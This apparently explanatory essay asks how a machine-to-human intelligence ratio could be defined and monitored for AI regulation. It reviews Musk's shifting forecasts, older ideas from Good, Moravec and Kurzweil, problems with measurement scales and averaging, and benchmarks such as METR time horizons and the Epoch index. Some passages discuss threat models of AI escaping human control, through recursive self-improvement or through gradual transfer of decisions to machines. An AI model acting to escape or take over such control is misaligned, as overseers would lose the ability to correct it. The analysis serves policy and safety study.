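# Monitoring and regulating the ratio of machine to human intelligence

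## Where the idea of a machine-to-human ratio comes from

A machine-to-human intelligence ratio is any figure that divides a measure of what machines can do, or of what they produce, by the same measure for people. It has no agreed definition, and dividing computing speeds, test scores or hours of work would give enormously different answers. Every version reflects the same worry that once machines do far more of the world's thinking than people do, control over events will pass to them permanently. Anyone who has to decide whether to regulate AI before that happens needs to know what to count, how fast the count is changing, and whether any particular value matters.

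Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, brought the idea to a wide audience. In May 2024, at the Milken Institute's Global Conference in Los Angeles, he said that the biological share of all intelligence shrinks every month and will eventually be "less than 1 per cent", Euronews reported. He said human minds would remain as a "backstop". He gave neither a date nor a unit. If *b* is the biological share, the ratio of machine to human intelligence is (1 − *b*)/*b*, so a share of 1 percent means a ratio of 99 to 1. The ratio is one, or parity, when the share is one half. Musk's forecast was about a trend, not the state of AI in 2024. According to Axios' *Musk*, he told the same audience that SpaceX used "basically no AI" and that AI had been "terrible" at his questions about rocket engines.

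The speed at which such a ratio could change explains some of the alarm. The human population grows by less than 1 percent a year, so nearly all the change comes from machines. Suppose that machines start with 1 percent of the total and that their output grows tenfold every year, roughly the pace Musk has claimed for AI hardware. The ratio would go from 1:99 to 99:1, an increase by a factor of about 9,800, in four years. If machine output only doubled each year, the same change would take a little over thirteen years. At the tenfold pace, a government that waited for parity would have two years left before the human share fell to 1 percent.

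### How Musk's forecasts have fared

Musk has since attached dates to two events: AI becoming smarter than any one person, and AI exceeding everyone put together. The date for the single person has slipped. In April 2024 it was the end of 2025, as Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, reported. By September 2025 it was 2026, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk predicts AI could surpass human intelligence by 2030* (2025). On 31 August 2026 Musk wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, set the first and last of these forecasts side by side and scored the 2025 one as a miss. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the AI industry. He says he twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply.)

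Musk's predicted date for AI to become smarter than all humans combined has also moved. In the spring of 2024 he gave 2029, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*, and that October he said "2029, 28, something like that" in a conversation excerpted by New Atlas. In January 2026 he was "confident" of 2030, as Fortune (2026) reported. In July 2026 he guessed "roughly five years", or about 2031, in the interview with *The Economist* transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He had also said five years in April 2024, 27 months earlier.

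A forecast whose date moves back a year every year is little use for judging timing. Musk also has a stake in his forecasts. Marcus complains that the errors always run in the direction that lifts Musk's share prices, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* makes a similar remark about his optimism, since SpaceX builds AI systems and Tesla builds humanoid robots. The trend may still be real, because progress can be fast even when the predicted dates slip, and it has been very fast since 2024. But the forecasts are too unreliable to use for setting a regulatory timetable.

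Musk's statements also use different measures. In April 2024 he said that the total "sentient compute" of AI would exceed all humans. In October he said that AI would be able to do what all humans combined can do. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026) recounts a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in which Musk agreed that people would become a "microscopic minority" of intelligence. He argued that an AI using a million times as much electricity as civilisation does would still need only about a millionth of the sun's output (the true fraction is nearer a hundred-millionth). This argument concerns the upper limit on AI, not how much intelligence a given amount of electricity produces, and the ratio can't be computed without that figure.

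### Older versions of the idea

The idea that machines might surpass people by improving themselves dates from the early years of artificial intelligence research. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion." Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument doesn't involve a ratio, because the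 threshold is a single machine that is better than the best humans at design, regardless of the total amount of machine intelligence in the world.

The idea of the ratio began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who asked how much computing power would match a human brain. In *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, the one piece of neural tissue whose function engineers had learned to imitate. The retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions per second. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

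Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, extended the calculation to the whole species. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) estimates the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and that of humanity, taken as ten billion brains, at 10²⁶. Kurzweil projected that by the mid-2040s a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A world that spent a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times the capacity of all human brains every year. He used this ratio of machine to human capacity to date the "singularity", a break in history beyond which prediction fails, to 2045.

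Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 for about $1,600, performs about 8 × 10¹³ standard-precision operations per second, close to his figure for a brain. Kurzweil expected a hundred times that for a thousand dollars by around 2020, which was too early, though counting lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap. His better-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open. He called it conservative in 2024, when many people thought it wild, and fewer would call it wild now. The comparison with brains covered only what the hardware could support, and human-level intelligence would also require the right software.

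### What the machine side consists of

That software is the *model*, a very large set of numbers together with the program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. *Training* sets the numbers by adjusting them repeatedly so that the outputs improve on many examples or tasks. *Inference* is running the finished model to do work. A developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as the hardware allows, whereas a person takes about twenty years to train and can't be copied. This is the main reason the machine side of the ratio can grow much faster than the human side.

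*Compute* means computing power. Engineers measure it in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, counting the total for a training run and the number per second for a chip. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models of its time, and laws usually define frontier models by their training compute. An *agent* is a model that works towards a goal over many steps, for example by running programs, reading the results and trying again, whereas a plain chatbot only answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to give different models, and sometimes people, the same test.

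As of December 2026, the leading commercially available models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, a weekly survey by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the two equal scores on one index that pools many benchmarks and scores three points apart on another. Working as agents, such models often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading laboratories and have settled mathematical questions that specialists had left open for decades. Their abilities are uneven, however, and Marcus's list of things that people still do better starts with not making things up. Mowshowitz thinks that, if trends continue, superhuman AI researchers or systems able to do all remote work might arrive within a year, but he adds, "We also might not." Musk has gone further, posting on 22 November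 2026 that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item that srmanuel (2026), in *Welcome to the Singularity*, reposted on an internet forum.

### What people fear at the tipping point

A tipping point is a level past which change reinforces itself or people can no longer choose to reverse it. People have two fears about it, which need to be considered separately because either could come true without the other.

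One fear is that AI progress will outrun human understanding. This is Good's intelligence explosion, now called recursive self-improvement. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes it as AI systems improving themselves, each generation building the next, until the result is a superintelligence beyond human control, and reports that many people in San Francisco think the process may be a few months off. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic and the whole industry in September 2026 and who thinks that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already". Feedbagel's *Will Marshall warns humanity is unprepared for the coming AI intelligence explosion* summarises an essay from June in which Marshall, a physicist, wrote that humanity isn't ready for the coming intelligence explosion.

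The other fear is that decisions pass from people to machines. Marshall (2026) returned to it in December in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writing that "key decision-making across global society could be transferred from humans to machines" and that the point at which this could happen is approaching. He hopes for a world in which people and AI systems live side by side and neither controls the other, a hope Fišić (2026) presented to Croatian readers in *Ljudska rasa nije spremna za dolazak superinteligencije*.

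Humans could hand over control to machines gradually, without an intelligence explosion or a hostile machine. The legal scholar Thomas Smith describes how in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Smith considers a machine whose advice is reliably better than an official's own judgment. Deferring to it is rational each time, so there is no moment at which the official should obviously refuse. But institutions come to demand reasons only from those who depart from the recommendation, and over a career officials lose the ability to judge without it. Even before the latest models, experts were divided about whether people would stay in control. In a canvass that Elon University published, 44 percent hoped or expected that by 2035 the design of smart machines would let people easily stay in control of most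 decisions made with the machines' help.

Musk has argued that people who hold 1 percent of all intelligence will hardly be in charge of the other 99 percent. In the July interview he thought it unlikely that people would still be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees, which nobody expects to run a world that contains humans. That comparison concerns the gap between individual minds, whereas the 1 percent is a share of total intelligence. A high ratio of machine to human intelligence is neither sufficient nor necessary for people to lose control. Calculators and computers already do nearly all of the world's arithmetic without being in control, because people choose what to calculate. A few very capable systems, on the other hand, might take control while their share of the total was still small. A high ratio would still make it harder for people to check what the machines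 were doing, because they wouldn't have enough time.

Musk told *The Economist* that he couldn't halt AI if he wanted to, and that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it", because abundance is the most likely outcome. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026), in December 2026 he still put the chance of a runaway superintelligence killing nearly everyone above zero, and argued for keeping people around because they have proved reliable on Earth and digital superintelligence has not.

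### The ratio in law

The case for acting earlier predates the current AI boom. In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora's Brain Be Regulated?*, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno pointed out that no rules covered engineering that might produce a machine of human intelligence, although many covered experiments that might accidentally produce a "smart" laboratory animal. Moreno argued that after the event "a recall may be beside the point", so he suggested a review before critical steps, like the one that precedes clinical trials.

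No law or public agency appears to use a machine-to-human intelligence ratio, under that name or an obvious variant. The closest quantity in the research literature is the *embodiment factor*, which *Living Together* (2017) defines as the ratio between how much information an entity can communicate and how much it can compute. It describes a single person or machine, so it doesn't compare the totals for machines and humans. Existing laws and proposals do cover some of the measurements a machine-to-human ratio would need, such as the compute used in a training run or the share of AI research that AI systems do.

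A legislator who wanted a single overall ratio of machine to human intelligence would first have to define the quantity being compared. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, holds that this can't be done, because nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) includes a more modest version of the problem. In it, the researcher Lipton observes that a calculator is far "smarter" than people at arithmetic and far less capable at higher mathematics. The calculator's ratio to a human therefore depends on which skill is tested.

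## Choosing what to compare

As with the calculator, any machine's ratio to people depends on which quantities form the numerator and the denominator. A monitor, meaning an official or agency that has to watch the ratio and say when AI needs regulating, must therefore decide what to compare before any data come in.

The choice of what to compare can determine the verdict by itself. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) applied several families of definitions to the same systems. The paper assessed the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 already amounted to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities) because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a profile of separate abilities or on how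 efficiently a system learns something new. Under definitions based on economic value, it couldn't be settled without evidence that machines had taken over people's work. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the verdicts are only illustrative. Even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions.

### Five candidate ratios

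The easiest ratio to measure compares the best AI system with one expert on the same tasks. A monitor who tracked it would see the approach of Good's threshold, the point at which a machine can design machines better than any person can. The ratio reveals little about whether people remain in control. For example, people continued to run chess tournaments after computers became superhuman at chess in the late 1990s. The ratio also leaves out how many copies of the system are running.

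Comparing the best AI system with one expert sets a low bar, because people do most important work in groups. A drug company can do far more than any chemist in it, so another option is to compare the best system with a whole organisation. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, points out that people invented bureaucracies and markets to process more information than one mind can handle, and that the outputs of both are often as hard to explain as a machine's. On this view, people have lived for centuries with institutions whose intelligence exceeds any individual's, and have used auditors, inspectors and judges to restrain them.

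Comparing AI with organisations would warn a monitor of a system, or a team of copies, that could do what only a company, a ministry or an army can do now. Either could appear while machines still did a small share of the world's work. The comparison would be slow and expensive because organisations don't take standardised tests. Danzig's precedent is only partly reassuring, because controls on bureaucracies developed over centuries and Danzig expects there to be much less time to develop them for machines. An organisation also consists of people, who can refuse an order or tell a newspaper about it.

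Musk's 99 to 1 ratio compares the total thinking done by machines with the total done by people. *The Turing Ratio* (2003) proposed an earlier, related measure, which compares machine and human performance on each task and weights the tasks by how often they come up and how much they matter. A ratio of totals would show how far the economy depends on machines and whether people still have time to check them, but it would miss a handful of very capable systems. The weights also cause problems. Suppose machines take over translation, do ten times as much of it as people did, and the price falls by 99 percent. At market prices, their output is worth a tenth of what the human translators' was, so the takeover looks like a decline in translation. Brock similarly points out that a translator doesn't become less intelligent when machine translation drives down her rates.

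A narrower count covers only research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) measures AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. It sets parity at the point where AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would. Because research would drive an intelligence explosion, this ratio is well suited to monitoring for one, and a monitor can narrow it further to research on AI itself. The ratio leaves out courts, ministries and armies, where people could hand over control without any speed-up in science.

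Addressing that second fear requires measuring the share of consequential decisions that machines make. Someone has to list these decisions, which might include who gets a visa, how a ministry spends its budget and whether a weapon fires. Signatures are poor evidence of who decided, because Smith's official, who can no longer judge without the machine, still signs everything, and each decision is recorded as human. A monitor could count how often officials depart from the machine's recommendation, but a rate near zero could mean either that the advice is excellent or that officials have stopped checking it. Planting a few wrong recommendations and counting how many are approved would help distinguish the two. The starting point is already below 100 percent human judgment because, as Danzig notes, societies rely on markets and bureaucracies for many such decisions.

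The ratio of machine to human research effort is the better guide to runaway progress, while the share of decisions made by machines is better for judging loss of control. The ratio of total machine to human thinking is a poor guide to either, and none of these ratios covers both fears.

### Why intelligence resists division

A monitor that tries to measure intelligence itself may still have to choose what to compare. Psychologists have tried to measure intelligence for more than a century. In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, Edwin Boring (1923) wrote in the *New Republic* that "intelligence is what the tests test", which he offered as a narrow starting point. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a common factor, which he likened to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time. He also insisted that special abilities matter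 separately, noting that the army had competent surgeons who rated low on its tests. A year earlier, in the same magazine, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had warned in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* that numerical results make it easy to mistake an intelligence test for a foot rule or a pair of scales.

The common factor found in human abilities need not exist in machines. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo observes in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* that lists of human abilities may group quite different things together only because they occur together in humans. Computers reached superhuman level at Go about twenty years after they reached it at chess, longer than anyone would expect a gifted player to need to move from one game to the other. A single score that describes a person fairly well can therefore be badly misleading about a machine.

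Definitions are plentiful. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They found the collection less chaotic than it looks, since many of the entries describe an agent that interacts with its surroundings, succeeds at goals and adapts to new ones. They boiled these down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The same pair, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turned that phrase into a formula:

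Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, which could be a person or a program, and μ is an environment, such as a game, that gives rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

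Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because that requires finding the shortest program that produces each environment. To find it, you would have to know what every shorter program does, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs ever stop. A tester could only approximate the sum with a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter didn't know what a human would score, and they wondered whether the human brain, which is specialised for human senses, would do much better than some learning algorithms.

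Another weakness of the formula is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of language brings any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Another choice gives the theoretically perfect agent nearly the lowest score. The languages in their proofs are contrived, but nobody had found a satisfactory way to say which ones are natural. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) also objects to the weighting, because environments of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to simplicity used to justify the weights.

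Even if a monitor could compute the score, the ratio of two scores wouldn't be a sensible measure of relative intelligence. Leike and Hutter note that every score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because some environments reward every agent and others reward none. They think it natural to choose the weights so that an agent acting at random scores one half. With those weights, no agent could score twice as high as the random one, however capable it was.

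Brock's objection would apply even to a perfect test. He takes it from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that an attribute is a quantity only if larger amounts of it are made up of smaller ones, as a two-metre plank is made up of two one-metre lengths. Research would have to establish whether intelligence has that structure, but according to Michell, psychologists built tests without first investigating this.

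### Scores without a true zero

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four kinds of measurement scale. A nominal scale only labels things, as bus numbers do. An ordinal scale ranks them, as the Mohs scale ranks minerals by which one scratches which. Brock points out that corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or a number of workers, has equal steps and a zero that means none of the thing, so it is the only one of the four on which "twice as much" has a meaning.

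If a machine scores 150 on a test and people average 100, the ratio is 1.5. If the testers then add 900 points to every score, the ratio falls to 1,050/1,000, or 1.05, even though the answers, the order and the 50-point gap stay the same. The same thing happens with temperature. The ratio of 20°C to 10°C is 2, but in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36.

IQ has this defect because of how testers define the scale. They set the average at 100 and usually let 15 points stand for one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. An IQ of zero is therefore 6.7 standard deviations below average, not an absence of intelligence. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has proposed a rule with the same defect. Brock quotes him as saying that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". For two models trained with 10²⁴ and 10²⁶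 FLOP, the logarithms are 24 and 26, a ratio of 1.08. If we count the compute in units of 10²⁰ FLOP instead, the logarithms are 4 and 6, a ratio of 1.5.

Scores still have uses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, rates AI's command of language in ordered levels. A system at level 1 matches keywords and one at level 2 writes grammatical sentences, and we can rank them without assuming that the second is twice the first. If a test's steps are equal, a monitor can also divide one gap between scores by another. Suppose the typical person scores 100, the best expert 125 and the machine 150. The machine's lead over the typical person is then twice the expert's, and adding 900 to every score leaves that unchanged. Michell, however, thinks nobody has established that the steps are equal. Stevens acknowledged that researchers who treat ranks as amounts break the rules but often get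 useful results.

### How the averaging rule decides the verdict

Even if the monitor has proper ratios for single tasks, a minister may want one figure for a machine that is 10 times as good as people at one task and half as good at another.

| Averaging rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 5.25 | Machine far ahead |
| Geometric mean (square root of 10 × 0.5) | 2.24 | Machine ahead |
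| Harmonic mean (average the reciprocals, then invert) | 0.95 | Just short of parity |
| Weakest task | 0.5 | Machine well behind |

The right rule for combining scores depends on how the tasks are combined in practice. Suppose we measure ability by speed, and a job consists of two tasks that each take a person an hour. If the machine takes 6 minutes on one and two hours on the other, it finishes the job in 2.1 hours, while a person takes 2. Its overall speed relative to the person is 2/2.1, which is the harmonic mean of its relative speeds on the two tasks. If a person takes over the machine's weak task, the two together finish in 1.1 hours, 1.8 times as fast as the person alone. The weakest task matters most to whether machines could manage without people. For safety, the strongest task may matter most if it is breaking into computers, and any average would understate the machine's ability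 at it.

The arithmetic mean can also give contradictory results. With the machine-to-human ratios used so far, the mean puts the machine ahead by a factor of 5.25. If the ratios are inverted, so that people are a tenth as good as the machine at one task and twice as good at the other, the mean is 1.05, which puts people ahead. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, but it depends on how the monitor divides up the work. Splitting the machine's weak task into four, with the machine half as good as people at each, lowers the geometric mean from 2.24 to 0.91.

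Real scores are just as sensitive to the choice of average. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, rates systems against a well-educated adult in ten equally weighted areas of ability. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got 58 percent by arithmetic mean. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, averaged the same ten scores and got 16 percent by geometric mean and 0 by harmonic mean, largely because GPT-5 had scored zero for storing long-term memories. The 16 percent also depends partly on how that zero is handled. A single zero makes any geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a millionth of full marks. A replacement value ten times as large would have given about 20 percent. Fourati prefers to average over a range of rules, which gives 24 percent, but someone still has to choose the range.

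### People who use AI

People and AI increasingly produce work together, and it isn't obvious how much of it to count as machine work. Suppose a programmer alone finishes one job a day, an AI agent alone finishes three, and the two together finish five. If the agent gets credit for everything beyond the programmer's one job, the ratio of machine to human work is 4 to 1. If the programmer gets credit for everything beyond the agent's three, the ratio is 3 to 2. If the agent counts as the programmer's tool, all five jobs are human work.

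Hernández-Orallo favours counting the tool as part of the person. He argues that people with "AI extenders" are more capable and should take tests with them, just as many mathematics exams allow calculators. This is sensible for measuring what people can get done, but it would work badly for monitoring the ratio. The human score would rise with every new model, so the ratio could stay near one while people contributed less and less.

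The monitor also can't work out how well people and machines perform together from how well each performs alone. *A Test for Evaluating Performance in Human-Computer Systems* (2022) covered 79 experimental results, dividing the performance of human-computer teams by a baseline such as people alone or the computer alone. The average ratio was about 1, meaning no gain from teaming up. Those experiments predate today's agents, and the ratio may well be higher now.

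Human ability could also fall. If reliance on AI cut people's unaided ability by a fifth, the ratio would rise by a quarter with no improvement in the machines. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) model mathematically how such a decline might unfold, and they acknowledge that the evidence for it is thin. In one experiment they review, 54 adults wrote essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a language model were worse at quoting what they had just written. This is a short-term effect on one task, and it doesn't show whether people lose any ability permanently.

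The monitor should record the performance of machines alone, people alone, and the two together. If joint performance rose while that of people alone fell, people would be growing more productive but also more dependent on machines, and no single ratio would show both changes.

### Counting people instead of points

Brock's objection doesn't apply to a ratio whose unit is a person. The work of a set of AI systems can be measured in *human-equivalents*, the number of people it would take to do the same work. Zero human-equivalents means that the systems do no work. The amounts can also be added. If one set of systems does the work of 1,000 accountants and another does the separate work of 500 more, together they do the work of 1,500. Three thousand human-equivalents is then twice as many, and nobody has to assume that intelligence is a quantity. This is a good reason for a monitor to measure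 the work that AI systems do rather than score intelligence.

The count still depends on which work it includes. Suppose a person can multiply two long numbers in a minute. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of 1976, could do 160 million operations a second, equal to the output of 9.6 billion such people, more than are alive today. By that count, machines passed humanity half a century ago. The monitor has to exclude work that nobody would ever have given to people, but it is not obvious where the exclusions should stop.

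More people can't always make up for less ability either. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the strongest chess player of the time, won a game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four world-class players. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the game to show that better ability can be worth a vast number of extra people. There may be no number of average players who equal one Kasparov. The same could hold for an AI system that does what no group of people can, and the number of people equal to it would then be undefined, even though such systems are the ones a monitor most needs to measure.

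The human side of the comparison is also becoming hypothetical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* counts how many researchers it would take to do the same work "absent frontier AI", which keeps the unit of comparison fixed as people adopt better tools. But fewer researchers work without frontier AI each year, so whoever monitors the ratio will increasingly have to guess what such researchers could have done.

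A count of human-equivalents also doesn't distinguish between kinds of work. A thousand human-equivalents answering customers' emails add as much to the total as a thousand designing the next AI model.

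## Measuring one system against people

Researchers have to test what one AI system can do before anyone can count how many people a set of systems could replace. They have four main ways of doing this: measuring how long a task a model can finish, combining its scores on many benchmarks, comparing it with a list of human mental abilities, and giving it real work. In late 2026, a monitor could have used these methods to rate the leading models either above or below parity with people.

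### Time horizons

METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*. This is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR starts by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming and research. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the method, explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it. If two people finish in four hours and nine hours, the length is √(4 × 9), or six hours. The calculation leaves out anyone who gave up, even after twenty hours, so hard tasks can look shorter than they are.

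METR then gives the model the same tasks, with no time limit and a generous limit on how much text it may produce, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose β is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The model then succeeds on 80 percent of 3-hour tasks and 99 percent of tasks that take about 7 minutes. An employer who needs 99 percent reliability could therefore use the model only for tasks of about 7 minutes or less, so a monitor should never quote a horizon without its success rate.

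The 50 percent horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Over the whole period it doubled about every seven months, but growth has sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, against roughly threefold before 2024, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. At the tenfold pace, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to a working month (about 167 hours) by spring 2027. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there about a year later. One reader of the same post noticed that the 50 and 80 percent horizons, which used to rise in step, were diverging. If so, β is changing, and a monitor can't work out one horizon from the other.

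The bigger problem is a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the larger set still has relatively few tasks that the latest models can't do. When a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures to fit a curve to, so horizons of 15 and 50 hours could produce almost the same results. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive, since timing three people on a month-long task takes three months of skilled labour and yields one data point.

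METR also lacks the staff to measure every model. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that it measures some models long after their release and others never. A gap in the series is therefore not evidence that a new model is weak.

The time horizon is best at showing how fast one kind of ability is growing. Even a precise horizon wouldn't be a machine-to-human ratio, because it leaves out the machine's speed and cost. A model with a 12-hour horizon might take twenty minutes or two days to do a task that takes a person 12 hours. No particular horizon marks parity either, since people can keep a project going for years.

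### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two. Early models all score near zero on them and later models all score near the maximum, so no single test covers the whole history. The research institute Epoch AI deals with this by joining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, which introduced the method, presents it as an early attempt. The core of it is a formula, which *A benchmark is a sensor* explains in terms of three quantities:

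expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 would score 50 percent, one at 160 would score 73 percent, one at 170 would score 88 percent and one at 180 would score 95 percent. Above 150, each ten-point gain in capability adds less to the score than the one before.

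Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. If models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, B links A to C even though A and C have no test in common. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a score.

Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead at 169 in October 2026. The ratio of 169 to 150 is meaningless because Epoch chose the zero point for convenience, as IQ testers did. A monitor can still compare gaps between scores. GPT-6 Astra is 19 points above GPT-5, which is 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a little over a year separates each pair. On this index, progress has been fast and fairly steady. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain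 corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation still holds, a 19-point gain corresponds to roughly a fourteenfold increase.

The exact values are uncertain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra 166, three points less than Mantell and Stewart do. Only three points separated the top five models in October. Epoch warns that adding new results can shift a model's value even if its own results are unchanged. The total also hides differences between fields. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

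In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian method. This method finds many sets of capabilities and difficulties that fit the scores well, rather than the single best fit, so each model gets a range of plausible values. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, expects the change to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allow direct comparisons between models. If one model comes out ahead of another in 70 percent of the plausible sets, a monitor can report a 70 percent chance that it is more capable, which is more honest than declaring a winner on a one-point lead.

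*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) describes a weakness in the new method that grows as models improve. The S-shaped curve never reaches 1, so a perfect score would imply infinite capability. Whoever runs the index must therefore replace, or "clip", a score of 100 percent with something slightly lower. On a test with a slope of 0.1, clipping to 99 percent implies a capability 46 points above the test's difficulty, while clipping to 99.9 percent implies 69 points. The model's scores on other tests pull the estimate back towards a sensible value, but this correction weakens as more of those scores are perfect.

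### Adding people to the index

A ratio would need a human score, and the ECI has none. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to supply one in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) by treating nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as additional models taking the tests. Nearly everyone does well on visual puzzles such as those in the ARC-AGI tests, but most people can only guess at GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern, so a single scale couldn't rank people and machines correctly on both tests.

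The Lab therefore gave every person and model four separate abilities, and the comparison came out differently for each:

| Ability | Frontier models in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Above every human group |
| Long tasks done as an agent | About level with a skilled generalist |
| Abstract puzzles | Probably above average adults, below experts |
| Older question-answering tests | Unknown, because no recent model has taken them |

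Even these conclusions depend on assumptions. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test and test-taker had a score, and the calculation at first gave different answers each time it was run. The Lab had to add the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last. Four of the ten final runs still placed people differently, and in those runs the models hadn't yet passed average adults on puzzles.

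The science result is also weaker than it sounds, because the tests reward breadth of recall. Every model since 2023 beats the human groups on that scale, yet the 2023 models were plainly not better at science than scientists. Because no chemist remembers the whole field, experts score 43 percent on one chemistry test while the best model scores 81 percent.

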